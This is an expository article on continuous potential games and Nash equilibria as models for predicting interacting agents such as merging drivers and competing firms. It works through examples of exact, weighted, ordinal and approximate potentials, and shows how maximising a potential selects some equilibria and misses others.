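# Continuous Potential Games as Models of Multi-Agent Behaviour: Computing, Refining and Selecting Nash Equilibria for Prediction

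## Using Nash equilibrium to predict what interacting agents do

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide. When a driver on a motorway on-ramp comes up beside a car in the main lane, the sensible speed for each depends on what the other is about to do. The same is true of two firms setting prices for rival products. Forecasting either party alone leaves out this interaction, so the usual approach is to forecast them together by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which nobody gains by changing only their own. John Nash introduced the idea in 1950, and it is now used in economics, biology and engineering. Equilibria can be hard to find, and there are often several. They are much easier to find in continuous potential games, where the choices are real numbers and one shared function captures every player's incentive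 to move, but this structure alone does not determine which equilibrium to expect.

### Actions, utilities and equilibria

An agent is any party whose choices the model must account for, such as a driver or a firm. Its action is what it chooses, here a vector (an ordered list) of real numbers, and the joint action is the list of all agents' actions. Agent i's action is denoted a_i, and everyone else's actions are denoted a_−i. Each agent has a utility, u_i(a_i, a_−i), a number that the model assumes the agent maximizes. A driver's utility can include a penalty for forcing somebody else to brake, so utility need not mean money or selfishness.

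A best response is an action that gives agent i the highest utility available while the others' actions stay fixed. In a Nash equilibrium every agent plays a best response, so that

u_i(a_i, a_−i) ≥ u_i(a_i′, a_−i)

for every agent i and every alternative action a_i′. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, put this as an announcement test: if all the players revealed their choices at the same moment, none of them would want to think again. The test concerns one agent at a time. Two agents may still both do better by moving together, and an equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it.

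With continuous actions this definition asks for a lot. To confirm that a driver has no better action, one has to compare the chosen position with every other position on the road, and when utility has several peaks there is no general shortcut. Ratliff, Burden and Sastry (2014), in *On the Characterization of Local Nash Equilibria in Continuous Games*, regard the task as generally intractable and work with something weaker. A joint action is a local Nash equilibrium if around each agent's action there is some open set, however small, in which that agent can find nothing better. Derivatives at a single point are then enough. If each agent's utility has a zero first derivative and a negative second derivative in that agent's own action, the joint action is a local Nash equilibrium. (For vector actions, the matrix of second derivatives has to be negative definite.)

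A car just behind another may gain nothing by moving slightly forward or back, but still gain by overtaking. Its position then meets the condition for a local equilibrium but not for a full one. Engle, Zhitnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search*, warn that a local equilibrium may not correspond to any full equilibrium, and that a robot following a local equilibrium may behave badly. Geiger and Straehle (2020), in *Learning game-theoretic models of multiagent trajectories using implicit layers*, say they use local equilibria mainly for tractability, but found that in highway merging these seem to match the outcomes one would intuitively list.

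Geiger and Straehle treat a driver's whole path as one action, defined as the sequence of the car's positions on the road surface at successive time steps. With a step of 0.2 seconds and a seven-second horizon, each car's action consists of 35 positions, or 70 numbers. Utility accumulates over the steps, with penalties for such things as straying from the lane centre or accelerating hard. The definitions above apply unchanged, so an equilibrium is a set of paths, one per car, such that no driver would prefer a different path given the others' paths.

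The drawback is that each agent commits to its path at the start. Game theorists call this an open-loop game. In a feedback game, agents instead choose rules for responding to whatever situation they meet. Engle and colleagues, whose planner also works with whole trajectories, accept this limitation because computing a new equilibrium at every time step would take too long.

### The two-driver game

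A much smaller game shows most of the difficulties. Two drivers choose positions a1 and a2 along a lane, each a single number, with larger numbers further ahead. Their utilities are

u1 = −(a1 − d/2)² − θ/(|a1 − a2| + 1)

u2 = −(a2 + d/2)² − θ/(|a1 − a2| + 1)

The squared term represents the driver's preferred position. Driver 1 prefers d/2 and driver 2 prefers −d/2, so d is how far ahead driver 1 would be if both ignored each other. The last term penalises both drivers equally for being close, and θ sets the size of the penalty. The 1 in the denominator keeps the penalty finite when the cars are at the same position. Geiger and Straehle use a term of the same form for the distance between highway drivers.

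Take θ = 4 and d = 0, so that both drivers want the same spot and neither wants to be near the other. Suppose driver 1 is ahead, and write g = a1 − a2 for the gap. Setting the derivative of each utility in the driver's own action to zero gives

−2a1 + 4/(g + 1)² = 0

−2a2 − 4/(g + 1)² = 0

and therefore a1 = 2/(g + 1)² and a2 = −2/(g + 1)². Subtracting one from the other gives g = 4/(g + 1)², or g(g + 1)² = 4. The left side grows with g, so only one positive gap solves the equation, and that gap is 1. The joint action is (0.5, −0.5). The second derivative of each utility in the driver's own action is −2 − 8/(g + 1)³, which equals −3 at this gap, so the local test succeeds. With driver 2 ahead, the same steps lead to (−0.5, 0.5).

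Large moves need a separate check. At (0.5, −0.5), driver 1 has a utility of −0.25 − 2 = −2.25. The best position behind driver 2 is about −0.95, which would lower driver 1's utility to about −3.66. Driver 1 does not gain by switching, and by symmetry neither does driver 2, so both joint actions are Nash equilibria, not just local ones. The two cars never share a position in equilibrium, because from any shared position each driver gains by moving away in at least one direction.

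### Two modes and their average

These utilities do not favour either order, so a sensible forecast assigns a probability to each of the two outcomes, such as one half to driver 1 ahead and one half to driver 2 ahead. Forecasters call these outcomes modes. Geiger and Straehle's predictions take this form. In their merging example, the red car goes first in one mode and the yellow car goes first in the other, and each mode is a local Nash equilibrium.

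Averaging the two equilibria, (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), would predict (0, 0), where the drivers collide. Each driver's utility there is −4, compared with −2.25 in either equilibrium.

Worse, squared error, a common way to score forecasts, favours predicting the collision. A forecast of (0, 0) is off by 0.5 for each driver whichever outcome occurs, so its total squared error is always 0.5. A forecast of (0.5, −0.5) is exactly right half the time and has a total squared error of 2 the other half, which averages 1. Predicting the collision, which never happens, therefore gives half the average error of predicting an outcome that happens half the time. Fitting a single trajectory by squared error causes the same problem whenever the order of the cars is uncertain.

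### Existence, computation, selection and play

With two drivers who each choose one number, a few lines of algebra were enough to find the equilibrium. In larger games, four questions need separate answers: whether an equilibrium exists, whether anyone can compute it, which one the agents will play if there are several, and whether they will play one at all.

Some games have no equilibrium in definite actions. In rock-paper-scissors, for any pair of throws, at least one player would do better by changing. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium if players may randomise. Hillas and Kohlberg (1996), in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, give two extensions to continuous actions. Fan and Glicksberg showed in 1952 that an equilibrium exists, again with randomising, if utilities are continuous and action sets are compact (for real vectors, closed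 and bounded). Debreu's theorem of the same year removes the need for randomising, but it also requires convex action sets and utilities that are quasi-concave in the agent's own action. When that action is a single number, quasi-concavity means that the utility cannot dip between two peaks. The two-driver game violates quasi-concavity. With driver 2 at −0.5, driver 1's utility has one peak in front of driver 2, a lower one behind, and a dip in between. The game still has equilibria because it has a potential function. Without some such structure, a planner may find no equilibrium, a possibility that *Search-Based Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning Using Game Theory* (2025) acknowledges for its own traffic scenes and leaves to future work.

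Proving that an equilibrium exists does not show how to find it. The survey *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) lists the difficulty of searching continuous, high-dimensional driving spaces as a main limitation of Nash equilibrium, alongside its strong assumptions about rationality. Engle and colleagues address this difficulty with two nested searches. The outer search extends joint trajectories step by step over a graph of feasible motions. For each candidate, the inner search looks for a path to the same end point that is better for one robot by its own objective, while the other robots' paths stay fixed. If it finds one, the method rejects the candidate. This takes seconds on their driving and racing scenarios.

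A game can also have several equilibria. In one lane merge with three vehicles, Engle and colleagues obtain four distinct ones, ranging from an aggressive squeeze into the gap to an over-cautious wait. Ratliff and colleagues describe a game with infinitely many. Two people in adjoining rooms choose a1 and a2 and have costs of a1²/2 − a1a2 and a2²/2 − a1a2. Each person's best response is to match the other, so every point with a1 = a2 is an equilibrium. Multiplying the coupling term in one person's cost by any factor other than 1 leaves (0, 0) as the only equilibrium. A list of modes makes sense only when the equilibria are isolated, as they are for the two drivers.

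Whether people play an equilibrium is an empirical question. Holt and Roth describe experiments in which behaviour converges quickly to equilibrium in some games, while equilibrium remains a poor predictor in others. People often cooperate to some degree in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting whatever the other does but both would earn more if both cooperated. In *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006) observe that the winners of rock-paper-scissors tournaments never play the equilibrium, which is to choose uniformly at random. Two drivers who each respond perfectly to what they expect can still collide if each expects the equilibrium in which the other gives way.

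Khakpour, Li and colleagues (2026) tested equilibrium predictions of driving fairly directly in *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections*. They calibrated a game on 819 vehicles at four intersections in Washington, D.C., using equilibrium to resolve conflicts, "not as a claim that drivers solve games". With ten parameters tuned to each vehicle's own trajectory, the game reproduced positions to within 1.00 m on average. On 96 held-out vehicles, with only the route known, the mean error was 7.42 m, still the lowest of the models they compared. But in cross-validation, the game's error was only 0.33 m lower than that of a variant in which drivers plan independently. Modelling how drivers respond to each other helps, but most of the error evidently has other sources.

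### Refinement, selection and advice

Refinement means narrowing the set of equilibria to those that meet some further requirement. Selection means predicting which single equilibrium the agents will play, or the probability that they will play each one. According to Hillas and Kohlberg, refinement addresses faults in particular equilibria, while selection addresses the problem of having too many.

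One of their examples illustrates refinement. Player 1 can end the game at once, with payoffs of 2 for player 1 and 5 for player 2, or let player 2 choose between payoffs of (4, 1) and (0, 0). In one equilibrium, player 1 ends the game because player 2 threatens to choose (0, 0). But player 2 would lose by carrying out that threat, which is a good reason to reject the equilibrium. This kind of argument cannot separate the two drivers' equilibria at d = 0, because they are mirror images and any requirement that treats the drivers alike must keep both or reject both. Choosing between them requires something outside the utilities, such as a right-of-way rule or a local habit.

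Van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, recounts that Nash's original argument for his equilibrium started from the principle that a rational prediction should be unique, and asked which predictions players could know about without wanting to depart from them. When a game has several equilibria, this argument first needs a theory of selection. Geiger and Straehle use "refinement" and "selection" in a more statistical sense. Refinement keeps the few equilibria that agents are most likely to choose, and selection means learning their probabilities from data.

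When a game has several equilibria, it is easier to advise the players than to predict what they will do. Holt and Roth point out that if advice to all the players is not an equilibrium, at least one of them would do better to ignore it when the rest comply. Someone advising two drivers on who goes first can pick either order, announce it, and expect both to go along. Engle and colleagues' planner makes a similar choice by returning the equilibrium that scores best on an overall objective supplied by the user. In one case study in *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026), two vehicles meet in a constrained space, and the competing strategies can differ only in how they select among equilibria. A forecaster cannot choose which driver goes first, so if both orders are equally likely, an unqualified prediction that driver 1 goes first is wrong half the time,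 even if it would have been good advice. Shoham and colleagues complain that researchers studying learning agents often don't state whether they are trying to advise or to predict.

Advising only one driver is harder because the advice depends on a forecast of what the other will do. Geiger and Straehle simulated a self-driving car that has to make an emergency stop beside an on-ramp while another car is trying to join. Their solver returned two local equilibria. In the first, the self-driving car stops completely and the other car merges in front of it. In the second, the self-driving car keeps rolling slowly and the other car merges behind it. The better plan depends on which equilibrium the other driver expects, and knowing both drivers' utilities is not enough to determine that.

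## What makes a game a continuous potential game

In the two-driver game, both drivers incur the same penalty for being close, and the rest of each driver's utility depends only on that driver's own position. These two properties are enough to give the game a potential function, a single function of the joint action that, when one driver moves, changes by exactly as much as that driver's utility. Most games have no such function, so it helps to know which assumptions about drivers or firms produce one, and how large the errors are when those assumptions are slightly false.

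### Exact potentials

Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley set out the theory of potential games in 1996. A game is an exact potential game if there is a function ψ such that

u_i(a_i′, a_−i) − u_i(a_i, a_−i) = ψ(a_i′, a_−i) − ψ(a_i, a_−i)

for every agent i, every pair of actions a_i and a_i′, and every combination a_−i of the others' actions. The definition works equally well for finite games, which make easier first examples.

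*Potential Games* (Yildiz, 2024) uses a prisoner's dilemma in which both players earn 5 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 6 and the other player earns 0. Switching from cooperation to defection always raises a player's payoff by exactly 1, so the number of defectors is a potential.

Suppose player 1 defects, then player 2 defects, then player 1 goes back to cooperating, and then player 2 does too. The moving player's gains are 1, 1, −1 and −1, which must sum to zero because the potential ends where it started. Yildiz also gives the converse, that if the gains sum to zero around every loop of four moves, the game has an exact potential. This potential is unique apart from an added constant, because changing one agent's action at a time leads from any joint action to any other, and the definition fixes the change in ψ at each step.

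### Weighted and ordinal potentials

Yildiz next raises player 2's payoff for mutual defection from 1 to 2. The gains around the loop become 1, 2, −1 and −1, which sum to 1, so there is no exact potential, even though both players still gain by defecting whatever the other does. The number of defectors still rises whenever a player gains by switching, but it no longer measures how much player 2 gains.

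*Ordinal Potentials in Smooth Games* (Ewerhart, 2017) defines three weaker kinds of potential game. In a weighted potential game, each agent has a positive constant w_i, and the change in u_i is w_i times the change in ψ. In an ordinal potential game, only the direction has to match, so u_i rises if and only if ψ rises. In a generalised ordinal potential game, ψ must rise whenever the mover's utility does, but it may also rise when the mover is indifferent. Every exact potential is also weighted, every weighted potential is ordinal, and every ordinal potential is generalised ordinal. The modified prisoner's dilemma has an ordinal potential but no weighted one, because player 1's gain and loss around the loop cancel but player 2's do not, whatever the weights.

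Under any of these definitions, a joint action that maximises ψ is a Nash equilibrium, because if an agent could gain by changing its own action, that change would also raise ψ. In the ordinal versions, the change in ψ does not give the size of the agent's gain.

### The cross-derivative test

A game with continuous actions has infinitely many loops to check. Smooth utilities allow a shortcut. If ψ exists, letting a_i′ approach a_i in the definition gives

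∂u_i/∂a_i = ∂ψ/∂a_i

and differentiating again, this time in agent j's action, gives ∂²u_i/∂a_i∂a_j = ∂²ψ/∂a_i∂a_j. The same steps starting from agent j give ∂²u_j/∂a_i∂a_j = ∂²ψ/∂a_i∂a_j. The right-hand sides are identical, so for every pair of agents and at every joint action

∂²u_i/∂a_i∂a_j = ∂²u_j/∂a_i∂a_j.

The left side is how much a small move by agent j changes agent i's incentive to move, and the right side is the same effect with the agents swapped. In an exact potential game the two effects are equal. Monderer and Shapley proved that this condition is also sufficient when each action ranges over an interval and the utilities are twice continuously differentiable. With vector actions, the equality has to hold for each component of a_i paired with each component of a_j.

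The test is the loop condition applied to small loops. If agent 1 moves by h, agent 2 moves by k, and each then moves back in turn, the gains sum to about hk times the difference between the two cross-derivatives when h and k are small.

If the test succeeds, the potential at a joint action a can be recovered by integrating along a path to a from any fixed joint action. The integral adds up each agent's marginal utility ∂u_i/∂a_i multiplied by the change in that agent's action along the path. Equal cross-derivatives guarantee that every path gives the same total.

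Cournot duopoly, a standard model of competition between two firms, is a good place to try this. The firms choose quantities q1 and q2, and price minus unit cost is 12 − q1 − q2, so firm i's profit is q_i(12 − q1 − q2). Both cross-derivatives equal −1. To find the potential, first raise q1 from zero while q2 stays at zero. Firm 1's marginal profit is 12 − 2q1, which contributes 12q1 − q1². Then raise q2 with q1 in place. Firm 2's marginal profit is 12 − q1 − 2q2, which contributes 12q2 − q1q2 − q2². Together,

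ψ(q1, q2) = 12(q1 + q2) − q1² − q2² − q1q2.

This depends on the demand curve being a straight line. If price is a curved function Π(Q) of total output Q, firm i's cross-derivative is Π′(Q) + q_iΠ″(Q), so firms with different outputs have equal cross-derivatives only where Π″(Q) is zero. Yildiz notes that if the firms have the same constant unit cost c, the game still has the ordinal potential q1q2(Π(Q) − c). This is firm 1's profit multiplied by q2, so as long as q2 is positive, a change in q1 moves the potential and firm 1's profit in the same direction. The same holds with the firms swapped.

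### Common-coupled games

The drivers' game does not need derivatives. Geiger and Straehle define a class of games, which they call common-coupled, where each utility splits into three terms:

u_i(a) = com(a) + own_i(a_i) + oth_i(a_−i).

The first term is the same for all agents, the second depends only on agent i's own action, and the third only on the others' actions. Every such game is an exact potential game with

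ψ(a) = com(a) + own_1(a_1) + … + own_n(a_n).

To prove it, suppose only agent i changes its action. The last term of u_i stays the same, so u_i changes by the change in com plus the change in own_i. Every own term in ψ except agent i's stays the same, so ψ changes by the same amount.

For the two drivers this gives

ψ(a1, a2) = −(a1 − d/2)² − (a2 + d/2)² − θ/(|a1 − a2| + 1).

With θ = 4 and d = 0, the potential at the equilibrium (0.5, −0.5) is −2.5. If driver 1 drops back to −0.95, behind driver 2, the potential falls by about 1.41, to −3.91. Driver 1's utility falls by the same amount, from −2.25 to −3.66. The proof above still applies where the cars are level, but the cross-derivative test does not, because the proximity penalty has a kink there.

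The utilities of any exact potential game can be split this way, as u_i = ψ + oth_i, because u_i − ψ cannot depend on agent i's own action. Geiger and Straehle's definition is narrower only in requiring the split at every moment of a trajectory, with a common term that depends on where the agents are at that moment. Adding up the common term over time gives the potential for the whole trajectory.

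They interpret the common term as social norms or shared interests, such as traffic rules and the wish to avoid a crash, and each agent's own term as its individual inclinations. They say this puts the games closer to the cooperative end of the range than to the adversarial end.

### The potential is not welfare

Since every agent's incentives follow ψ, it is tempting to read ψ as a measure of how well the group is doing. The Cournot example shows why that is wrong. The potential is highest at q1 = q2 = 4, where it equals 48 and each firm earns 16. Joint profit is highest when each firm produces 3 and earns 18, and there the potential is only 45. (Whether people in laboratory markets produce 4 or 3 is an empirical matter.)

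Joint profit is 12(q1 + q2) − q1² − q2² − 2q1q2. It differs from the potential only in the interaction term q1q2, which appears twice in joint profit because it reduces both firms' profits. It appears once in the potential because each firm considers how extra output affects its own revenue and ignores the loss to its rival.

The two drivers have the same problem. The sum of their utilities contains the proximity penalty twice, and maximising that sum gives a gap of about 1.4 instead of 1. Each driver would then have a utility of about −2.16, compared with −2.25 in equilibrium, but neither gains by widening the equilibrium gap alone.

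The prisoner's dilemma is more extreme, since the potential is highest at mutual defection, the outcome with the lowest total payoff. In Yildiz's version, each player gets 1 for defecting (an own term) plus 5 if the other player cooperates (a term in the other's action). Removing the 5 changes nobody's incentives but makes mutual defection the best outcome for both. Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010) prove in *Flows and Decompositions of Games* that for any finite game there is another with identical incentives in which the equilibria in definite actions are exactly the Pareto optimal outcomes, those where nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. A forecaster therefore cannot infer from equilibrium choices alone whether the agents are happy with the result.

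### Unequal drivers

So far both drivers have cared equally about the gap. Give them separate weights, θ1 and θ2, and the cross-derivatives with driver 1 ahead become 2θ1/(g + 1)³ and 2θ2/(g + 1)³, where g is the gap. These are unequal, so there is no exact potential. But dividing each driver's utility by that driver's weight makes the shared terms identical again, and

ψ(a1, a2) = −(a1 − d/2)²/θ1 − (a2 + d/2)²/θ2 − 1/(|a1 − a2| + 1)

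is a weighted potential with w1 = θ1 and w2 = θ2. With θ1 = 6, θ2 = 2 and d = 0, one equilibrium is (0.75, −0.25). The gap is still 1, but driver 1, who cares three times as much about it, makes three quarters of the adjustment.

With three drivers, a weighted potential may not exist. Suppose driver 1 is twice as sensitive to driver 2 as driver 2 is to driver 1, driver 2 is twice as sensitive to driver 3 as driver 3 is to driver 2, and driver 3 is twice as sensitive to driver 1 as driver 1 is to driver 3. A weighted potential would need positive weights with w1 = 2w2, w2 = 2w3 and w3 = 2w1, but no such weights exist. Ewerhart shows that this kind of mismatch at an interior equilibrium also rules out the ordinal versions, provided the cross-derivatives there are not zero.

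Two agents can be enough to destroy the potential if one wants to be close and the other wants to get away. Take a pursuer and an evader with

u1 = −a1² + c·a1·a2

u2 = −a2² − c·a1·a2

where c is positive. The cross-derivatives are c and −c, and no positive weights can make them equal. An ordinal potential is also impossible. Pick any h > 0 and start at (−h, h). The pursuer gains by moving to h, which gives (h, h). The evader then gains by moving to −h, the pursuer gains by following to −h, and the evader gains by returning to h, which is where they began. Each move gains the mover 2ch². A potential of any kind would have to rise four times and end at its starting value.

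Ewerhart's more general result applies to smooth games with an interior equilibrium where each agent's utility curves strictly downward in its own action. If the best responses of two agents slope in opposite directions at that equilibrium, the game has no potential of even the weakest kind. Here the best responses are a1 = c·a2/2 and a2 = −c·a1/2, so their slopes have opposite signs and the game has no such potential, although it does have an equilibrium at (0, 0).

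A game can have a potential even when its players' interests conflict. Candogan and colleagues give an example with an exact potential that is also zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is always the other's loss. Each player has one action that takes 1 from the other, and this action gains the player the same amount whatever the other does. The pursuer and evader differ because each one's best move depends on where the other is, and in opposite ways. A driver who speeds up to close a gap that another driver is trying to enter acts somewhat like the pursuer.

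### Plans that unfold over time

*Potential iLQR* (Kavuncu, Yaraneri and Mehr, 2021) extends the idea to agents that steer continuously over a period of time. Each agent has a state, such as its position and velocity, that responds only to its own controls. It has a tracking cost for leaving its intended path or using a lot of control effort, and a collision cost C_ij(x_i, x_j) for each other agent j, which depends on the distance between them. If C_ij(x_i, x_j) = C_ji(x_j, x_i) for every pair, the game has a potential equal to the sum of all the tracking costs plus each pair's collision cost counted once. Minimising this potential is a single optimal control problem, of the kind engineers already solve for one vehicle, and the solution is an equilibrium. In one experiment, two quadcopters starting at roughly the same altitude swapped positions and changed altitude to avoid each other.

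The proof repeats the common-coupled argument and relies on open-loop plans. When agent 1 changes its plan, agent 2's path stays the same, so agent 2's tracking cost, which is part of the potential, does not change. If agent 2 instead followed a feedback rule and braked in response, its tracking cost would change, which would change the potential by an amount that does not appear in agent 1's cost. The same thing would happen if agent 1's controls directly affected agent 2's motion.

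Guo, Li and Zhang (2024), in *An α-potential game framework for N-player dynamic games*, observe that most dynamic games are not potential games when agents use feedback policies. A dynamic game may not be a potential game even if the game in each state is one. Kavuncu and colleagues recompute the open-loop plan as the agents move. They consider this a valid approximation to feedback in many planning problems, though not in general.

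The symmetry condition applies to each pair separately, so agents 1 and 2 may care far more about hitting each other than agents 1 and 3 do. For quadcopters under one controller, the designer can choose to make each pair symmetric. Using the condition to predict people assumes that each of two drivers would give up the same amount of comfort or progress for an extra metre between them. But a cyclist next to a lorry has far more to lose from contact than the lorry driver has, and a driver following another car watches the gap closely, while the driver in front may hardly look back. If the driver in front ignores the gap completely, one cross-derivative is zero and the other is not, so even a weighted potential is impossible.

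In *Strategically Robust Game-Theoretic Multi-Agent Trajectory Optimization*, Qin, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026) examine how differences in caution affect the potential. Each aircraft plans as if an adversary could disturb the other aircraft's controls, within a fixed budget, to bring them as close to it as possible, so a larger budget makes it more cautious. The game keeps its exact potential if all the budgets are equal. If they are unequal, Qin and colleagues only hypothesise that an ordinal potential might still exist under certain conditions. They also note that the game would still have a weighted potential if agents put different weights on the distance cost, as in the two-driver example.

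Differences between people that amount to one constant per person are therefore manageable, but differences in the shape of their concern, or in whom they pay attention to, can be much harder to handle. Geiger and Straehle assume a common term before fitting their model to data, so if real drivers are asymmetric, this will show up only as worse predictions.

### Measuring the distance from a potential game

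Real utilities will rarely pass the test exactly, so it helps to know how far off they are. For finite games, Candogan and colleagues represent the game as a network whose nodes are joint actions. A link joins any two nodes that differ in one player's choice, and is labelled with what that player gains by switching. They prove that every finite game splits uniquely into three parts. In the potential part, the gains sum to zero around every loop. In the harmonic part, incentives run in cycles, and the gains from all switches available at a node sum to zero. In the nonstrategic part, each player's payoff depends only on the others' actions, so this part affects nobody's choices.

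In the modified prisoner's dilemma, the gains around the loop summed to 1. Spreading this evenly over the four links gives a harmonic part of 1/4 per link. Each incentive in the nearest potential game therefore differs from the original by 1/4, so at any equilibrium of the potential game, no player can gain more than 1/4 by switching in the original game.

At the other extreme, the pursuer and the evader can choose only the positions h and −h. The payoff terms that depend only on a player's own position are then constant, which leaves matching pennies, where one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ. This game is purely harmonic, and Candogan and colleagues show that almost all harmonic games lack an equilibrium in which players don't randomize.

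Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues turn this decomposition into a score in *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025). The score is higher for games that are closer to having a potential. They ran standard learning algorithms on random finite games and found that play rarely converged to equilibrium when the score was below 0.4 and mostly did when it was above 0.6. The algorithms also failed to converge in all-pay auctions, where losing bidders also pay, which scored very low when bidders knew each other's valuations. They did converge in first-price and second-price auctions, which scored much higher. The average score of random games fell as the number of players or actions grew, which suggests that large games without special structure are usually far from having a potential.

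These results do not carry over directly to continuous actions. *On the Decomposition of Differential Game* (Zhou, Dong and colleagues, 2024) explains that when actions can be any real vector, the harmonic part in the usual mathematical sense is always zero. The paper replaces it with a "vector potential" part, under which the actions of agents who each follow their own gradient may cycle or diverge to infinity.

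*Differentiable Game Mechanics* (2019) takes a simpler approach, which works at one joint action at a time. It collects the derivatives of every agent's marginal utility in a matrix and splits the matrix into a symmetric and an antisymmetric part. The game has an exact potential if and only if the antisymmetric part is zero everywhere. For the pursuer and evader, the antisymmetric part has entries c and −c. For the drivers with weights 6 and 2, the cross-derivatives at the equilibrium above are 1.5 and 0.5, so the antisymmetric entries are 0.5 and −0.5. But the drivers' game has a weighted potential, and rescaling the utilities makes the antisymmetric part zero. A distance of this kind depends on the units of each agent's utility, which do not affect behaviour, so one should try rescaling before concluding that a game is far from a potential game.

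Guo and colleagues measure the error in the incentives themselves. A game is an α-potential game if some function Φ satisfies

|[u_i(a_i′, a_−i) − u_i(a_i, a_−i)] − [Φ(a_i′, a_−i) − Φ(a_i, a_−i)]| ≤ α

for every possible move by a single agent. Maximising Φ then gives an α-Nash equilibrium, a joint action from which nobody can gain more than α. (They work with costs and minimise.) If a solver only gets within ε of the best value of Φ, the guarantee becomes α + ε, as *An α-Potential Game Approach to N-Player Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* (2026) spells out for both open-loop plans and feedback policies.

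Guo and colleagues construct Φ by integrating marginal utilities along a straight line, as in the Cournot example, except that the integral may differ along other paths. They also bound α by four times the largest total difference between cross-derivatives, scaled for the size of the moves. Any game with bounded utilities has some α, since Φ = 0 works with α equal to twice the largest absolute utility, so the concept is useful only when α is small.

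For two drivers with weights 4.2 and 3.8, the ordinary potential with θ = 4 gives α = 0.2, half the difference in weights. This guarantees that neither driver can gain more than 0.2 at the potential's maximiser, (0.5, −0.5), but the actual gain available there is less than 0.001. The bound is loose because α covers every possible move, including moves out of a collision, while the drivers are already near their best positions.

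For the pursuer and evader with positions between −1 and 1, the smallest possible α is 2c. The four moves in the loop described earlier gain the movers 8c in total, but any Φ returns to its starting value, so at least one move must have an error of 2c or more. Straight-line integration from the origin gives Φ = −a1² − a2², which achieves this bound. Its maximiser, (0, 0), is the exact equilibrium, though this cannot be inferred from α alone.

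Large groups can be easier to model this way. Guo and colleagues show that when each agent responds only to the overall distribution of the others' states and actions, α shrinks in proportion to 1/N as the number of agents N grows, even if the agents differ. *Limit Theory for N-Player α-Potential Games* (2026) develops new constructions of Φ and bounds on α for such sequences of growing games. The 1/N result may help with crowds or markets, but not with two cars at an on-ramp, where each driver responds to one particular driver.

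## Which Nash equilibria the potential function finds

In an exact potential game, a joint action is a Nash equilibrium if and only if no agent can raise ψ by moving alone. At a maximum of ψ, several agents moving together cannot raise it either. A search for maxima therefore finds equilibria, but it can miss those where a joint move would raise ψ.

### From maxima to equilibria

Global maxima of ψ are Nash equilibria, and a similar argument shows that local maxima are local Nash equilibria. If ψ has a local maximum at a, no joint action within some distance r of a has a higher potential. If one agent changes its action by less than r while the others keep theirs, the new joint action is still within r of a, so neither ψ nor that agent's utility increases.

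A game with an exact potential, continuous utilities and compact action sets has a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium. The potential is a sum of utility changes along a path that moves one agent at a time, so it is continuous when the utilities are. It therefore has a maximum on the compact set of joint actions, and that maximum is a Nash equilibrium. Unlike Debreu's theorem, this result doesn't require quasi-concave utilities.

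The two drivers can choose any position on an endless lane, so the set of positions is not compact. With θ = 4 and d = 0, however, the potential is −4 at (0, 0) and below −4 wherever a1² + a2² exceeds 4. The maximum must therefore lie in the compact region within a distance of 2 from the origin.

Without compactness there may be no equilibrium. *Equilibria and Approximate Equilibria in Infinite Potential Games* (Voorneveld, 1996) gives an example in which two players each name a whole number and receive their own number minus the other's. The sum of the two numbers is an exact potential, but either player can always gain by naming a larger number.

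Ordinal potentials are less reliable even on compact sets. Voorneveld constructs a game with actions x and y between 0 and 1 and continuous utilities

u1 = xy⁶/(x² + y²)³

u2 = x⁶y/(x² + y²)³

with both set to zero at (0, 0). The function xy/(x² + y²)³, also set to zero at the origin, is an ordinal potential. It grows without limit as x = y shrinks towards zero, and Voorneveld proves that no other ordinal potential for this game has a maximum either. The game does have an equilibrium. When the other player's action is positive, each player's best response is that action divided by √5, so the only equilibrium is (0, 0), where the potential above is at its lowest.

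### Equilibria that are not maxima

Exact potentials can miss equilibria too. Suppose two agents choose actions between −1 and 1 and both have the utility

ψ(a1, a2) = −a1² − a2² + 3a1a2.

If agent 2 plays 0, agent 1's utility is −a1², which is highest at 0. The same is true with the agents swapped, so the origin is a Nash equilibrium. It is a saddle point of the potential ψ, which falls when either agent moves alone but rises to t² when both move to the same nonzero action t. The maxima of ψ are the corners (1, 1) and (−1, −1), where ψ is 1. These corners are the game's only other Nash equilibria.

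The test for a local Nash equilibrium uses only each agent's second derivative in its own action, which is −2 here for both. A maximum also depends on the cross-derivative, which is 3. The full matrix of second derivatives has eigenvalues −5 and 1, and the positive eigenvalue corresponds to the direction in which both agents move together.

A small change to the drivers' game produces the same pattern. The proximity penalty becomes 0.75/((a1 − a2)² + 1), which has no kink where the cars are level, and both drivers prefer position 0. The collision at (0, 0) is then a Nash equilibrium. A driver who moves 0.1 away alone loses more comfort than they gain from the wider gap, so their utility falls from −0.75 to about −0.753. If both move 0.1 in opposite directions, each driver's utility rises to about −0.731. The maxima of the potential have the cars about 0.47 apart, in either order. Searching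 for maxima therefore excludes the collision, even though it is a Nash equilibrium.

One reasonable argument for leaving saddles out is that they fail the stability test in *Rooted Potential and Static Stability in Games* (Milchtaich, 2023). In this test, agents switch one after another to a nearby joint action, and their gains from moving are added up and averaged over the possible orders of moving. The starting point is stable if the result is negative for every nearby destination. In a potential game the result is the difference in ψ between the destination and the starting point, so the stable joint actions are exactly the strict local maxima of ψ. In the first example, when the agents move from the origin to (0.1, 0.1), the first mover loses 0.01 and the second gains 0.02, so the total is positive and the origin is not stable.

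Best responses also lead away from the origin. Each agent's best response is 1.5 times the other's action, up to a limit of 1. If agent 1 moves to 0.1, agent 2 responds with 0.15, agent 1 with 0.225, and so on until both reach 1.

So if agents keep adjusting to one another, they are unlikely to remain at a saddle. But Nash's definition does not assume that agents keep adjusting, and agents who all expect the origin have no reason to leave it. Predicting with potential maxima therefore refines the set of equilibria, even if unintentionally.

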